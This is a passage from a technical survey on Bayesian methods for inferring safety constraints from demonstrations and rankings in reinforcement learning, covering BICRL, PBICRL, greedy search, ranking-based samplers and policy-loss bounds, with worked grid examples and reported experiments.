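P(D | C, λ) ∝ Πₜ exp( Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) )

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·1[a leads into C] + E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

where s′ is the next state and the rewards already include the inverse temperature. Liu and colleagues print the penalty term differently, as λ times the logarithm of an indicator that is zero for a forbidden action. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity whatever the value of λ, so their formula, taken literally, describes a hard constraint and contains no information about λ. The version above charges λ at each violation, which is how Papadimitriou and Brown describe their own penalties.

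In a deterministic world, each Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals the reward at that step plus V at the next state, so the values at the intermediate states cancel and the product simplifies to exp(R(ξ) − V(s₀)). When the penalty is infinite, V(s₀) is the logarithm of Z(C), and the expression equals Scobee and Sastry's likelihood for a whole trajectory. The product form also works in worlds with random transitions, and it still makes sense when some steps are missing, which is why BICRL can use partial trajectories. Papadimitriou and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods produced.

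Because the penalty is finite, the sampler can use demonstrations that break the rule. Suppose the demonstrator takes route B ten times and route A once, and the observer knows that the cells on B and C are harmless. If the constraint is hard, the trip by A means that A's cell can't be forbidden, so all ten trips by B must have been mistakes. The likelihood of the eleven trips is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a penalty of 4.3 on A's cell, it is 0.022, about 45 million times as high. The sampler would therefore assign the cell a moderate penalty, although the cell may be strictly forbidden and the demonstrator may have been careless once. The size of the penalty reflects both the severity of the rule and the demonstrator's lapses, which is another reason not to read much into it.

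The penalty also needs a prior. Liu and colleagues say that Papadimitriou and colleagues started from an uninformative prior. A flat prior doesn't work if the range of penalties has no upper limit, because large penalties all have nearly the same likelihood and the chain could drift towards ever larger ones. An upper limit, or a prior that falls off at high values, prevents this. PBICRL has a similar problem with features whose indicator is zero. Their penalties don't affect the likelihood, so they can drift freely until the sampler switches the feature on again.

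### Where the walk runs into trouble

A chain can sample from the 2⁸¹ possible constraint sets on an 81-cell grid because it only has to visit the probable regions. Samplers handle reward vectors with 81 continuous entries for the same reason, even though these have infinitely many possible values. But a chain that flips one cell at a time moves slowly. It makes about 400 proposals, on average, before it has tried to flip every cell at least once, and each proposal may require a new plan.

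With hard constraints, every set that a demonstration enters has a likelihood of zero, but if each cell can be constrained independently, the chain can still travel between all the other sets. Any collection of unvisited cells has a positive likelihood, so the chain can get from one such set to another by adding the missing cells one at a time and then removing the surplus ones. In a deterministic world with a uniform prior, it doesn't have to pass through an improbable set on the way, because under Scobee and Sastry's likelihood adding an unvisited cell never makes the demonstrations less probable.

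With hard constraints, the chain gets stuck if its starting set contains two or more cells that the demonstrations visit. Every set one flip away then also has a likelihood of zero, so the acceptance ratio is zero divided by zero. PBICRL starts from a random set, which is safe when penalties are finite. With a hard constraint and demonstrations that visit ten of the 81 cells, however, a random set excludes all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. Starting from the empty set avoids the problem.

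It also gets stuck when the cells aren't independent. Suppose the engineer knows that the obstacle is a single 3 × 3 block and wants to find its position. A demonstration that runs from the top of the grid to the bottom separates the possible positions on the left from those on the right. A chain that shifts the block by one cell at a time can never move from one side to the other, because the block would have to lie on the demonstrated path for a few steps.

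A finite penalty gives these intermediate positions a positive but possibly tiny likelihood. If the path crosses three cells of the block at a penalty of 10 each, the likelihood can fall by a factor of about e³⁰, or ten trillion, and the chain will in practice never cross. BICRL also samples the penalty, so its chain can cross while the penalty is small, then move to a larger penalty on the other side. For an obstacle with a known shape, it is simpler to propose an occasional long jump.

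Demonstrations provide little evidence about whether cells that nobody would visit anyway are forbidden, and improving the sampler cannot solve this problem. Route C is one example. Scobee and Sastry found another in their grid experiment, where the true rules prohibited a diagonal move up and to the left. The demonstrators were heading for a goal on the right and would almost never have made that move anyway, so their behaviour gave hardly any evidence of the prohibition. The same problem affects cells inside a large obstacle, because once the outer cells are forbidden, an agent has little reason or opportunity to reach the inner ones.

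For a cell far from the demonstrations, the posterior is nearly equal to the prior. A uniform prior over all sets gives each cell a 0.5 probability of being forbidden, so a typical sample would forbid about half of these remote cells, scattered at random. Calling this prior "uninformative" is misleading, because on an 81-cell grid it puts almost all its probability on sets with between 30 and 50 forbidden cells. An engineer who expects few constraints should use a prior that favors small sets. With a prior probability of 0.1 per cell, each additional forbidden cell makes a set nine times less probable, unless the demonstrations provide evidence that the cell is forbidden.

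### When everything is forbidden

Finite penalties create an ambiguity that hard constraints don't have. The table gives the likelihood of one trip by route B under each of the eight sets, first with a hard constraint and then with a penalty of 10 for each forbidden cell.

| Forbidden cells | Hard constraint | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1185 | 0.1185 |
| C | 0.1192 | 0.1192 |
| A | 0.9526 | 0.9523 |
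| A and C | 1 | 0.9997 |
| B | 0 | 0.000006 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.000006 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.0009 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.1185 |

Forbidding all three cells fits the data exactly as well as forbidding none, because the penalty lowers the value of every route by 10 and the likelihood depends only on the differences in value between routes. With this penalty, the posterior probabilities become 0.90 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.54 for C, so the observer now suspects a cell that the demonstrator just crossed.

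A few more trips by route B would remove the suspicion here, because neither "none" nor "all three" explains a repeated choice of B. If the demonstrator kept taking route A instead, both hypotheses would give each trip a likelihood of 0.876, and no number of trips could distinguish them. The same happens on a grid with any cell that every trajectory must cross exactly once.

The tie disappears if the demonstrator could have avoided all the penalties. Suppose staying at home earned a reward of 0 and each penalty was 20. With all three cells forbidden, even route A would be worth −10, and the demonstrator would almost certainly have stayed at home. If the model has no such option, an engineer who trusts the demonstrator can rule out any set that contains a demonstrated cell. This gives a cleaner posterior, but the method can no longer learn from careless demonstrations.

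### Splitting the grid into parts

Papadimitriou and colleagues also proposed Hierarchical BICRL, which infers constraints within parts of the state space and then combines the results. This could greatly reduce computation. Dividing a 9 × 9 grid into nine 3 × 3 blocks, for example, leaves 512 possible forbidden sets per block, or 4,608 in total, which is few enough to list without sampling. Each planning problem is also much smaller.

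Splitting the grid into blocks is most reliable when the reason for a detour lies in the same block as the detour. If a driver turns left in one block to avoid a wall in the next, an analysis of the first block has to include the value of leaving it by each exit, which depends on the constraints in the next block. Inferring constraints separately for each block may also lose the dependence between cells in different blocks.

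### Searching for one best set

Scobee and Sastry look for a single set of constraints instead of sampling. They add constraints one at a time and stop early so that the set doesn't grow to include every unvisited cell.

Their algorithm first computes how an agent with the nominal reward would behave without the unknown constraints. It then calculates the proportion of that agent's trajectories that would include each candidate state, action or feature at least once. Ordinary feature counts include repeat visits, so the algorithm tracks the proportion of trajectories that have already included each candidate and, at each step, adds only those that include it for the first time.

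The greedy method selects the candidate that eliminates the most probability without eliminating any demonstration, adds it to the set, and repeats the calculation. Finding the best combination of several constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. However, after two steps the greedy method is guaranteed to have eliminated at least 75% as much probability as the best pair of constraints, and after any number of steps at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

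The search stops when another constraint would bring the predicted trajectories only slightly closer to the observed ones. Scobee and Sastry measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and usually stop when the improvement is below 0.1. In a test on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method selected only correct constraints but missed the one on the diagonal move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data closely, but many of the selected constraints were false. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method located the obstacle but missed some of its cells and included three outside it.

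On the three routes, the method starts by forbidding A's cell, which eliminates 88% of the nominal probability and improves the fit by 2.08. Forbidding C's cell as well would improve it by only 0.049, so the search stops and returns {A}. The posterior probability is 0.435 for {A} and 0.457 for {A, C}. The greedy answer is reasonable, but it treats C as permitted when the evidence for and against forbidding it is almost evenly balanced.

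More trips by B don't change this, because the divergence depends on the proportions of the different trajectories, not on their number. The improvement from adding C is still 0.049 after a thousand trips, even though the posterior probability that C is forbidden would by then be almost 1. Choosing the most probable set from a BICRL chain has the opposite fault, because it would forbid C after one trip based on a difference of two percentage points.

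Greedy search is still used because it is simple and needs little computation. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses demonstrators who have different preferences but obey the same constraints. The method estimates which kind of demonstrator produced each trajectory, updates the estimated preferences, and then uses greedy search to add states that no demonstrator visited to the forbidden set.

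### Cheaper sampling of rewards, and what happens with constraints

Sampling rewards has become much faster since PolicyWalk. The 2024 paper by Bajgar and colleagues introduced ValueWalk, which reverses the order of the first two steps. It proposes a set of Q-values and works out the reward they imply:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Computing rewards from Q-values takes one line of arithmetic per state-action pair, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. The first calculation also has a usable gradient, so the sampler can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes distant points that are still likely to be accepted.

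Bajgar and colleagues compared how long each method takes to produce one effective sample, a measure that adjusts for the similarity between neighbouring samples in a chain. On a grid with 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds, a version of PolicyWalk with gradient-based proposals took 18, and ValueWalk took 0.77. Better proposals therefore made sampling about 13 times faster, and avoiding planning accounts for most of the remaining factor of 24.

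Neither improvement applies directly to a forbidden set. There is no gradient with respect to an indicator that is either zero or one. When the nominal reward is known and the penalty is fixed, only 2ᴺ reward functions are possible for N candidate cells, and a small change in the Q-values almost always gives a reward that isn't one of them. With a hard constraint, the Q-value of a forbidden action is minus infinity, and the formula can't recover a reward by subtracting one infinite quantity from another.

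ValueWalk can sample constraints if the engineer gives each cell its own continuous penalty and decides afterwards which penalties are large enough to count as prohibitions. Bajgar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a 3 × 3 grid with a reward of 10 at the goal, −30 in an unsafe cell next to it and −1 elsewhere. The demonstrations lasted 50 steps and never entered the unsafe cell. ValueWalk's posterior for that cell was strongly skewed towards negative rewards. AVRIL, a faster method that ignored the environment's dynamics, learned nothing about the cell because the cell didn't appear in the data. A constraint sampler depends on evidence from cells the demonstrator never entered, so it needs a model of where the demonstrator could have gone.

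In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues replaced the chain with Q-based variational inference. Their method, QVIRL, represents the posterior over Q-values by a Gaussian and adjusts its mean and covariance to fit the demonstrations and the prior. A neural network supplies these parameters, so the method can handle problems far too large for ValueWalk. On 100 random 8 × 8 grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. Policies based on QVIRL's average reward achieved 71% of the possible improvement over random behaviour, while ValueWalk's achieved 75%. The approximation was less accurate in the tails. When Bajgar and colleagues optimised policies for the worst 10% of the posterior, QVIRL's scored 50 on the same scale and ValueWalk's scored 62.

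A Gaussian is a poor approximation to the posterior over a constraint. With a penalty of 10, the value of route A in the three-routes problem is 0 with probability 0.90 and 10 with probability 0.10. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts about 36% of its probability between 2 and 8, where the true posterior has none. A larger penalty moves the two possible values further apart, and with a hard constraint the mean is infinite.

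The part of QVIRL that remains relevant is its modelling of correlations between Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues include these correlations because adding the same amount to the Q-values of all the actions in a state doesn't change the likelihood. The tie between forbidding all three routes and forbidding none has the same cause. An approximation that treated the three cells as independent would give each cell its own probability of being forbidden, but lose the information that either all three are forbidden or none are.

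A sampler can avoid some computation while keeping exact forbidden sets. When the likelihood uses optimal Q-values, forbidding another cell doesn't change the likelihood if the best plans after each action available in the demonstrated states already avoid that cell. The sampler can check this and skip recomputing the Q-values, much as PolicyWalk skips planning when its policy remains optimal. Permitting a cell again requires a different check, because it may allow a better plan. A likelihood based on ranked trajectories requires no planning, since it depends only on the rewards along those trajectories.

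For large or continuous problems, the usual solution is to approximate the posterior. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a variational method in which a neural network assigns each state-action pair a Beta distribution over its feasibility, a number between 0 and 1. Unlike a Gaussian, a Beta distribution can have most of its probability near the two ends, so it can represent a pair that is either clearly permitted or clearly forbidden. The method uses one minus the feasibility as a cost, which makes the constraint soft. Because each pair has a separate distribution, the method also doesn't represent which pairs are likely to be forbidden together.

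*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It fits the process to locally optimal demonstrations and draws several possible constraint functions from it. Each draw covers the entire space and preserves the correlations between nearby points. The Gaussian shape is less of a problem here because the distribution is over a continuous constraint function, with a threshold that separates permitted points from forbidden ones, rather than over the value of breaking the rule.

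## Inferring constraints from ranked trajectories

Sampling constraints from demonstrations usually requires solving a new planning problem for each proposed constraint. If a person instead ranks recorded trajectories from better to worse, the sampler only has to add up the rewards along them, and the trajectories don't have to come from an expert. However, some of the trajectories have to violate the constraint, and rankings provide little information about how bad a violation is.

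### Inferring rewards from rankings

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced a sampler called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. Its likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write R(τ) for the total reward of trajectory τ. The probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

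P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / ( exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂)) ) = σ( β(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Boltzmann likelihood for a choice between two options. At β = 1, a person picks the better trajectory 73% of the time if it leads by one unit of reward and 99.995% of the time if it leads by ten. The likelihood of a whole set of rankings is the product of these probabilities.

If the reward is linear in the features, R(τ) = w·Φ_τ, where Φ_τ is the sum of the features along the trajectory. The sampler computes and stores these sums once. Evaluating each proposed w then takes one inner product per trajectory, without planning or a simulator.

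Brown and colleagues tested this on Atari games, where the input is a screen image with no predefined list of features. They trained a neural network to compress each image into 64 numbers. The network learned to identify the action between two consecutive images, predict the next image, estimate how many steps separate two images, reconstruct the image, and reproduce the rankings. They then froze the network and sampled only the 64 reward weights. With 12 ranked demonstrations, which make 66 pairs, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. They estimate that ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample. In all five games, policies trained on the average sampled reward scored higher than the best demonstration.

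Another comparison of the two approaches used 100 random 6 × 6 grids. The ordinary method received optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX received the same number of random trajectories, correctly ranked. With two trajectories, which provide only one comparison, Bayesian REX had a policy loss of 1.78 and the ordinary method 0.04. With ten, both had a loss of about 0.02. When there were only optimal demonstrations and no human rankings, the ordinary method was clearly better once it had more than five demonstrations.

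### What changes when the unknown is a constraint

Bayesian REX can represent a constraint by giving each candidate cell a feature that equals 1 inside the cell and 0 elsewhere. The stored sum of that feature then counts the steps a trajectory spends in the cell, and the fast likelihood computation is unchanged.

The method loses the evidence from places the demonstrator avoided. If no ranked trajectory enters a cell, the cell's penalty is multiplied by zero in every comparison, so its posterior equals its prior. In the three-routes problem, ten demonstrated trips by route B make it almost certain that A's cell is forbidden, but ranking those trips against trips by route C would provide no information about that cell. The ranked set has to include a trip by A, which may have to come from a simulator if the violation is dangerous.

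A ranking that includes a violation may still provide little evidence of a constraint. We would expect a person to rank route B above route C even if C's cell were permitted, since B earns three points more. A comparison with a trajectory that earns less nominal reward than C is much more informative. If staying at home earns 0 and the person prefers it to C, the likelihood of that preference is 0.007 if C's cell is harmless and 0.993 if crossing it carries a penalty of 10. Starting from a prior probability of 0.5, this one comparison raises the probability of the penalty to 0.993, whereas it took 61 demonstrations of route B to reach 0.95. The ranked set should therefore include safe trajectories that earn less nominal reward than the violating ones.

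A hard constraint gives every violating trajectory a total reward of minus infinity. A safe trajectory then always ranks above a violating one, but the difference in reward between two violating trajectories is undefined. An engineer can exclude such pairs or use finite penalties.

Brown and colleagues rescale each sampled weight vector to length 1. A constraint sampler should skip this step when the nominal weights are known, because they already fix the units. In Papadimitriou and Brown's navigation task, for example, rescaling would change the true weights of 1, −10, −100 and −1 to about 0.01, −0.1, −0.99 and −0.01, even though the engineer knows the first weight is 1. However, skipping the rescaling removes the only upper limit on the size of a penalty.

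### How PBICRL works

Papadimitriou and Brown built PBICRL along these lines, with fixed nominal weights and an indicator that switches each penalty on or off. A person sorts the trajectories into groups, from best to worst, instead of comparing every pair. The method treats each trajectory as preferable to every trajectory in a worse group, and makes no comparisons within a group. Because the trajectories may differ in length, it uses the mean reward per step, R̄(τ), instead of the total:

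P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ( β(R̄(τ₁) − R̄(τ₂)) − m )

The margin m can differ between pairs of groups. With m = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to mean rewards.

The engineer sets the margins in advance, and the sampler runs the loop described earlier, flipping indicators and adjusting penalties. In the navigation task, it adjusts a penalty every fourth iteration by adding a Gaussian random number with a standard deviation of 0.1. To evaluate a proposal, it calculates each trajectory's mean reward and then the likelihood of all the comparisons between groups. After the last iteration, it returns the most probable penalties and indicators.

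A second version of PBICRL also infers where a constraint lies, for instance the position of a line that a robot must not cross. It adds a proposal that moves the line. Moving the line changes the number of steps beyond it, which makes the stored sums invalid, so each of these proposals takes longer to evaluate.

### Experiments with PBICRL

In the navigation task, a point moves towards a target past an orange region with a penalty of 10 and a red one with a penalty of 100. Papadimitriou and Brown provided 60 trajectories in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad) and averaged the results over five random seeds. With all margins at zero, PBICRL identified the two constraints but underestimated how much worse the red region was. A version without indicators also penalised the distance to the target and the time taken, which are not constraints. The indicators help because they can set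 a penalty to exactly zero.

A simulated robot arm had to reach a target near regions with penalties of 20 and 100. Papadimitriou and Brown found that, after the margins were tuned, policies based on PBICRL's weights were safer than policies based on the version without indicators.

They then tested the second version on two simulated running robots, a half-cheetah and an ant. The half-cheetah received a penalty of 50 for each step beyond position 8, and the ant a penalty of 100 for each step beyond position 10. The baseline was the method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, which alternates between training a policy and adjusting the constraint.

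| Measure | Robot | PBICRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the constraint's location | Half-cheetah | 0.073 | 69.74 |
| Squared error of the constraint's location | Ant | 0.20 | 103.37 |
| Running time in seconds | Half-cheetah | 3,298 | 20,650 |
| Running time in seconds | Ant | 3,165 | 22,703 |

The square roots of the errors in locating the line are about 0.3 and 0.4 units for PBICRL, and 8.4 and 10.2 units for the baseline, which placed the constraint near the robots' starting position. PBICRL took about a sixth as long as the baseline for the half-cheetah and a seventh as long for the ant.

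Much of the difference in accuracy comes from the data. For each robot, PBICRL received 100 trajectories labelled safe and 100 labelled as violations, while the baseline received 200 trajectories presented as good, some of which crossed the line. With labelled groups, even a simple rule should do well, such as placing the line at the furthest point that any safe trajectory reached. Papadimitriou and Brown don't report a comparison with such a rule, so the experiment shows that labelled violations are very useful, but not how much the Bayesian sampler adds.

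PBICRL's accuracy also depended on the number of trajectories. With 200 per group, the squared errors fell to 0.017 and 0.011. With 20 per group, the half-cheetah's error averaged 50.7 over the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 98.7. Four accurate runs and one that missed the line by about 16 units would produce roughly these figures.

Papadimitriou and Brown report only the most probable constraint from each run, which is the main gap for someone who wants to bound the risk of a policy. They mention safe policies and active learning as possible uses of the posterior, but they don't derive a bound from it or test whether its spread is accurate.

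The spread is probably too small, because the likelihood multiplies the comparisons together as if they were independent. Sorting 180 trajectories into three groups of 60 takes 180 decisions but generates 10,800 comparisons, so the likelihood counts about 60 comparisons for each decision. Placing one trajectory in the wrong group can affect 120 comparisons.

### Long trajectories dilute a violation

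Averaging prevents long trajectories from dominating the likelihood, but it also makes a brief violation look minor. Suppose two trajectories are identical except that one incurs a single penalty of 100. If both last ten steps, their mean rewards differ by 10 and the model predicts that a person will prefer the safe one 99.995% of the time. At 100 steps, the difference is 1 and the prediction is 73%. At 500 steps, the length of the trajectories in the running-robot experiments, the prediction falls to 55%. A person who saw the robot hit someone once in 500 steps would surely prefer the other trajectory more often than that.

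In the running-robot experiments this mattered less, because a robot that stays beyond the line incurs the penalty at every step. The model is least suitable for rare, brief events such as collisions.

Dilution can make the sampler overestimate penalties. For example, suppose two groups each contain 60 trajectories of 100 steps, identical except that every trajectory in the worse group has one violation. If a person sorts the groups perfectly, this gives 3,600 correct comparisons. The model predicts about 970 mistakes with the true penalty of 100 and almost none with a penalty of 1,000, so the larger penalty fits far better.

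An engineer can avoid dilution by using total rewards, as Bayesian REX does, or by having the person rank short segments of similar length. But total rewards again depend on trajectory length. If a task has a penalty of 1 per step, 100 extra steps lower the total as much as a violation with a penalty of 100.

### Large penalties saturate the likelihood

Without averaging, a penalty of 10 gives the safe trajectory a 99.995% chance of being preferred, and a penalty of 100 raises this to practically 100%. The 3,600 perfect comparisons are only 1.2 times as likely under a penalty of 100 as under a penalty of 10, so they barely distinguish the two penalties. Demonstrations had the same weakness in the three-routes problem.

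Rankings can show that a penalty is large enough, but they don't limit how large it might be. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) gives a sufficient size. If every trajectory has L steps and the rest of the reward is at most r_max in absolute value at each step, a penalty above 2L·r_max ensures that every safe trajectory outranks every unsafe one. The worst safe trajectory earns at least −L·r_max, while the best unsafe one earns at most L·r_max minus the penalty. For 100 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the threshold is 200. All larger penalties produce the same order between safe and unsafe trajectories.

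The prior therefore determines the upper tail of the posterior. With the 3,600 comparisons above and a uniform prior on penalties from 0 to 100, the posterior mean is about 54. Extending the prior to 1,000, with the same trajectories and rankings, raises the posterior mean to about 504.

PBICRL's acceptance rule has no prior, so its "most probable" penalty for the worst constraint can be just the largest one the chain visited. The chain also moves slowly. In the navigation task, it proposes a change to any given penalty in only one iteration in 16, and the changes are about 0.1 in size. Once the likelihood is flat, drifting a distance of 100 would take roughly 16 million iterations. In a shorter run, the estimate also depends on where the chain started, which may be why PBICRL underestimated the red region's penalty before the margins were tuned.

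If the person makes mistakes, the likelihood has a peak, but it is not a useful estimate of the true penalty. Suppose the person puts one violating trajectory in the safe group and one safe trajectory in the violating group. Of the 3,600 comparisons, 3,481 are correct, 118 are between trajectories with equal rewards, and one is wrong. The likelihood peaks at a penalty of ln(3,481), or about 8.2, whether the true penalty is 10 or 10,000. With 600 trajectories per group and the same two mistakes, it would peak at about 12.8.

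This matters little if the engineer only wants to know which features are constraints, because the indicators remain informative when the penalties are saturated, and a planner can treat every feature whose indicator is on as forbidden. It matters more if the planner will weigh violations against reward, or if the engineer wants to use the samples to bound returns, as Brown and colleagues do with Bayesian REX.

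### Margins and the strength of a preference

Papadimitriou and Brown introduced margins because a ranking doesn't record how much better one trajectory is than another. They illustrate this on a 3 × 3 grid with a good trajectory, a bad one through orange cells and a slightly worse one through red cells. The ranking would be the same if the large gap were instead between the orange and red trajectories.

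A margin subtracts a fixed amount from the better trajectory's lead. With β = 1 and a margin of 6, a lead of 1 has a likelihood of 0.7%, a lead of 6 has 50%, and a lead of 10 has 98%. The sampler therefore has to find penalties that separate the groups by more than the margin. But leads of 20 and 100 have almost the same likelihood, so a margin raises the lower end of the plausible range without limiting the upper end.

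To choose the margins, Papadimitriou and Brown ask the person for the relative sizes of the gaps between groups. In the navigation task, the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad groups. They ran the sampler with several candidate sets of margins, computed each group's average reward under the inferred penalties, and kept the set that came closest to this ratio. The chosen margins were 0 between the first two groups, 2.9 between the last two and 6 between the first and last, and they improved the inferred penalties considerably.

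The ratio in this test came from the true rewards, so the test doesn't show how well people can supply it. The robot-arm task suggests they may find it difficult. Its two penalties were 20 and 100, yet the gaps between its groups were roughly equal, because the mean reward also depends on how long each trajectory stays in a region and what other rewards it receives. Someone could therefore correctly report that the red region was five times as bad and still give the method the wrong ratio.

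Even a correct ratio between the penalties doesn't determine their scale, because multiplying both by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. To set the scale, the person has to compare a violation with something in the nominal reward, for example by stating how many extra minutes of driving they would accept to avoid crossing a lawn.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes the general case for questions of this kind in training language models. It proves that no algorithm can always identify the model a person most prefers from rankings of individual answers alone. For example, people nearly always prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and they prefer one without dangerous medical advice just as often, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same value.

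Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better of two answers, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The labellers estimated that this took them 6–10% longer per item. On held-out data, a model trained on the amounts predicted the strength of preferences with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on rankings. Judging a robot's violations is a different task, but the extra effort seems small enough to make the method worth trying. If a person refuses to name any acceptable detour or price, the engineer should probably model the rule as a forbidden set.

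Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when the difference in value is large. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them to recover these differences more accurately than the plain Bradley–Terry model, without additional questions.

### Asking directly whether a trajectory is safe

When the constraint is a forbidden set, its size as a penalty is irrelevant, and a simpler question is whether each trajectory broke the rule. If the person answers wrongly with probability ε, the likelihood is

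P("safe" | C) = 1 − ε if the trajectory avoids C, and ε if it enters C

With an error rate of 5%, labelling one trip by route C as unsafe raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.95 that its cell is forbidden. The label's effect is not diluted and does not saturate, and the sampler still doesn't need to plan.

A label also separates the rule from the person's other goals, whereas a ranking mixes them. In one of Lin and Brown's experiments, people with different preferred speeds but the same safety rule ranked trajectories, and those who wanted to go slowly supplied ten times as much data. The learned reward was higher for safe trajectories than for unsafe ones, but it was also higher for slow trajectories than for fast ones. PBICRL would have the same problem if the people ranking trajectories cared about something the nominal reward leaves out.

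An "unsafe" label doesn't show where in a trajectory the violation happened. Suppose an unsafe trajectory crosses ten cells, each independently forbidden with prior probability 0.1. A reliable label raises each cell's probability only to about 0.15, although at least one of the ten must be forbidden. If another trajectory crosses nine of those cells and is reliably labeled safe, the tenth must be forbidden. A posterior over sets of forbidden cells represents this dependence between cells.

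Most recent work on labels trains neural networks instead. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) start from the same idea that a trajectory segment is safe if every step is safe, so its probability of being safe is the product of the probabilities for each step. When the network is uncertain, this product becomes tiny and training becomes unstable. For example, 200 steps at 0.95 each give less than 0.0001. Their method, RLSF, instead gives every step the label of its whole segment, then classes a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

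With enough consistent labels, this rule classifies every unsafe state as unsafe, because these states never appear in a safe segment. It also misclassifies harmless states that often come just before an accident. Chirra and colleagues show that only single-step labels are guaranteed to remove this bias. A sampler over forbidden sets avoids the problem because each proposed set either contains a step or doesn't, so the product is always 0 or 1.

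In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) keep the product but train the network to output the logarithm of each factor, so that the product over a long trajectory becomes a sum. Each factor measures how much one more step lowers the probability that the trajectory is still safe. The method needs neither the cost nor the budget. On eight simulated tasks, it kept the average cost below the hidden budget of 25, using about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories per task. RLSF, which was given the budget, exceeded it on one task. In a small test with human labels, 100 trajectories were enough for TraCeS to outperform RLSF. Low and colleagues caution that the learned costs are useful for control but need not match the true ones.

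Saturation becomes a problem again when the aim is to learn a cumulative cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat a label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose cost exactly equals the limit. Once the network's predicted cost for an unsafe trajectory is well above the limit, the label does little to raise it further. The true cost can be far higher, since one collision often leads to others, so the model underestimates the average. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, policies trained with the plain Bradley–Terry model had a true cost of 27.

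Their remedy, which resembles PBICRL's margin, requires unsafe trajectories to exceed the limit by an amount δ, which they call a dead zone. The true cost in the navigation task was 18.5 with δ = 1, but the policies became too cautious with δ = 2. Li and colleagues proved that a dead zone increases the learned costs of unsafe trajectories, but the increase may not be the right size. They adjust δ during training by comparing the predicted and observed shares of unsafe trajectories, and they assume the labels are correct.

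These neural methods don't produce a posterior over constraints. If the number of candidate cells is manageable, an engineer can compute one by multiplying the label likelihood by the likelihood of any demonstrations. Demonstrations are good at revealing tempting shortcuts an expert avoids, while labels can cover places an expert has no reason to visit. In the three-routes problem, ten trips by route B settle whether A's cell is constrained but leave the probability for C's cell at 0.62. One label for route C, with a 5% error rate, then moves that probability to 0.97 or 0.08, depending on the label.

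## Bounding policy loss when the reward is unknown

Sampling from demonstrations or rankings gives an engineer many possible rewards or constraints, but it doesn't show whether a particular policy is good enough to use. For rewards, Brown and Niekum found a practical way to check this, which uses the sampled rewards to compute an upper bound on the policy's loss. An engineer can adapt their procedure to constraints, but several of its steps assume the unknown is an ordinary reward.

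### A loss for every sampled reward

The policy can come from anywhere, including a hand-written controller or a different learning algorithm. Its loss under weights w is the best return that any policy could achieve minus its own return:

L(w) = max over π′ of w·μ(π′) − w·μ(π)

Suppose a delivery driver can reach a house by a detour over six road cells, or by a shortcut over two road cells and two lawn cells. The engineer wants to evaluate a policy that takes the shortcut. Ignoring discounting, three sampled rewards might give these results:

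| Weight of a road cell | Weight of a lawn cell | Return of shortcut | Return of detour | Loss of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.1 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

If the first row is the most probable reward, an engineer who looked only at that row would conclude that the shortcut loses nothing. The other samples show that it could lose as much as 1.4.

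The loss compares the policy with the best policy for each sampled reward, not with the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum can therefore use partial or imperfect demonstrations, because they don't need to estimate the demonstrator's feature counts. They also average the loss over all starting states, including those where no demonstration began.

The bound also relies on Brown and Niekum's convention, followed in the table, that the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. Multiplying both weights in the last row by ten would raise the shortcut's loss to 14. Perfect demonstrations couldn't rule out these larger weights, because scaling up the weights only makes optimal choices more probable under the Boltzmann likelihood. On Brown and Niekum's test grids, where each cell has a single feature and γ = 0.9, the convention limits any policy's loss to 10.

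Even with this convention, a loss of 0.8 is hard to judge as acceptable or not. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) divides the loss by the difference in expected return between the best policy and one that chooses its actions at random. A policy then scores 0 if it is optimal and 1 if it does only as well as the random policy, whatever the scale of the reward.

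### Choosing which loss to report

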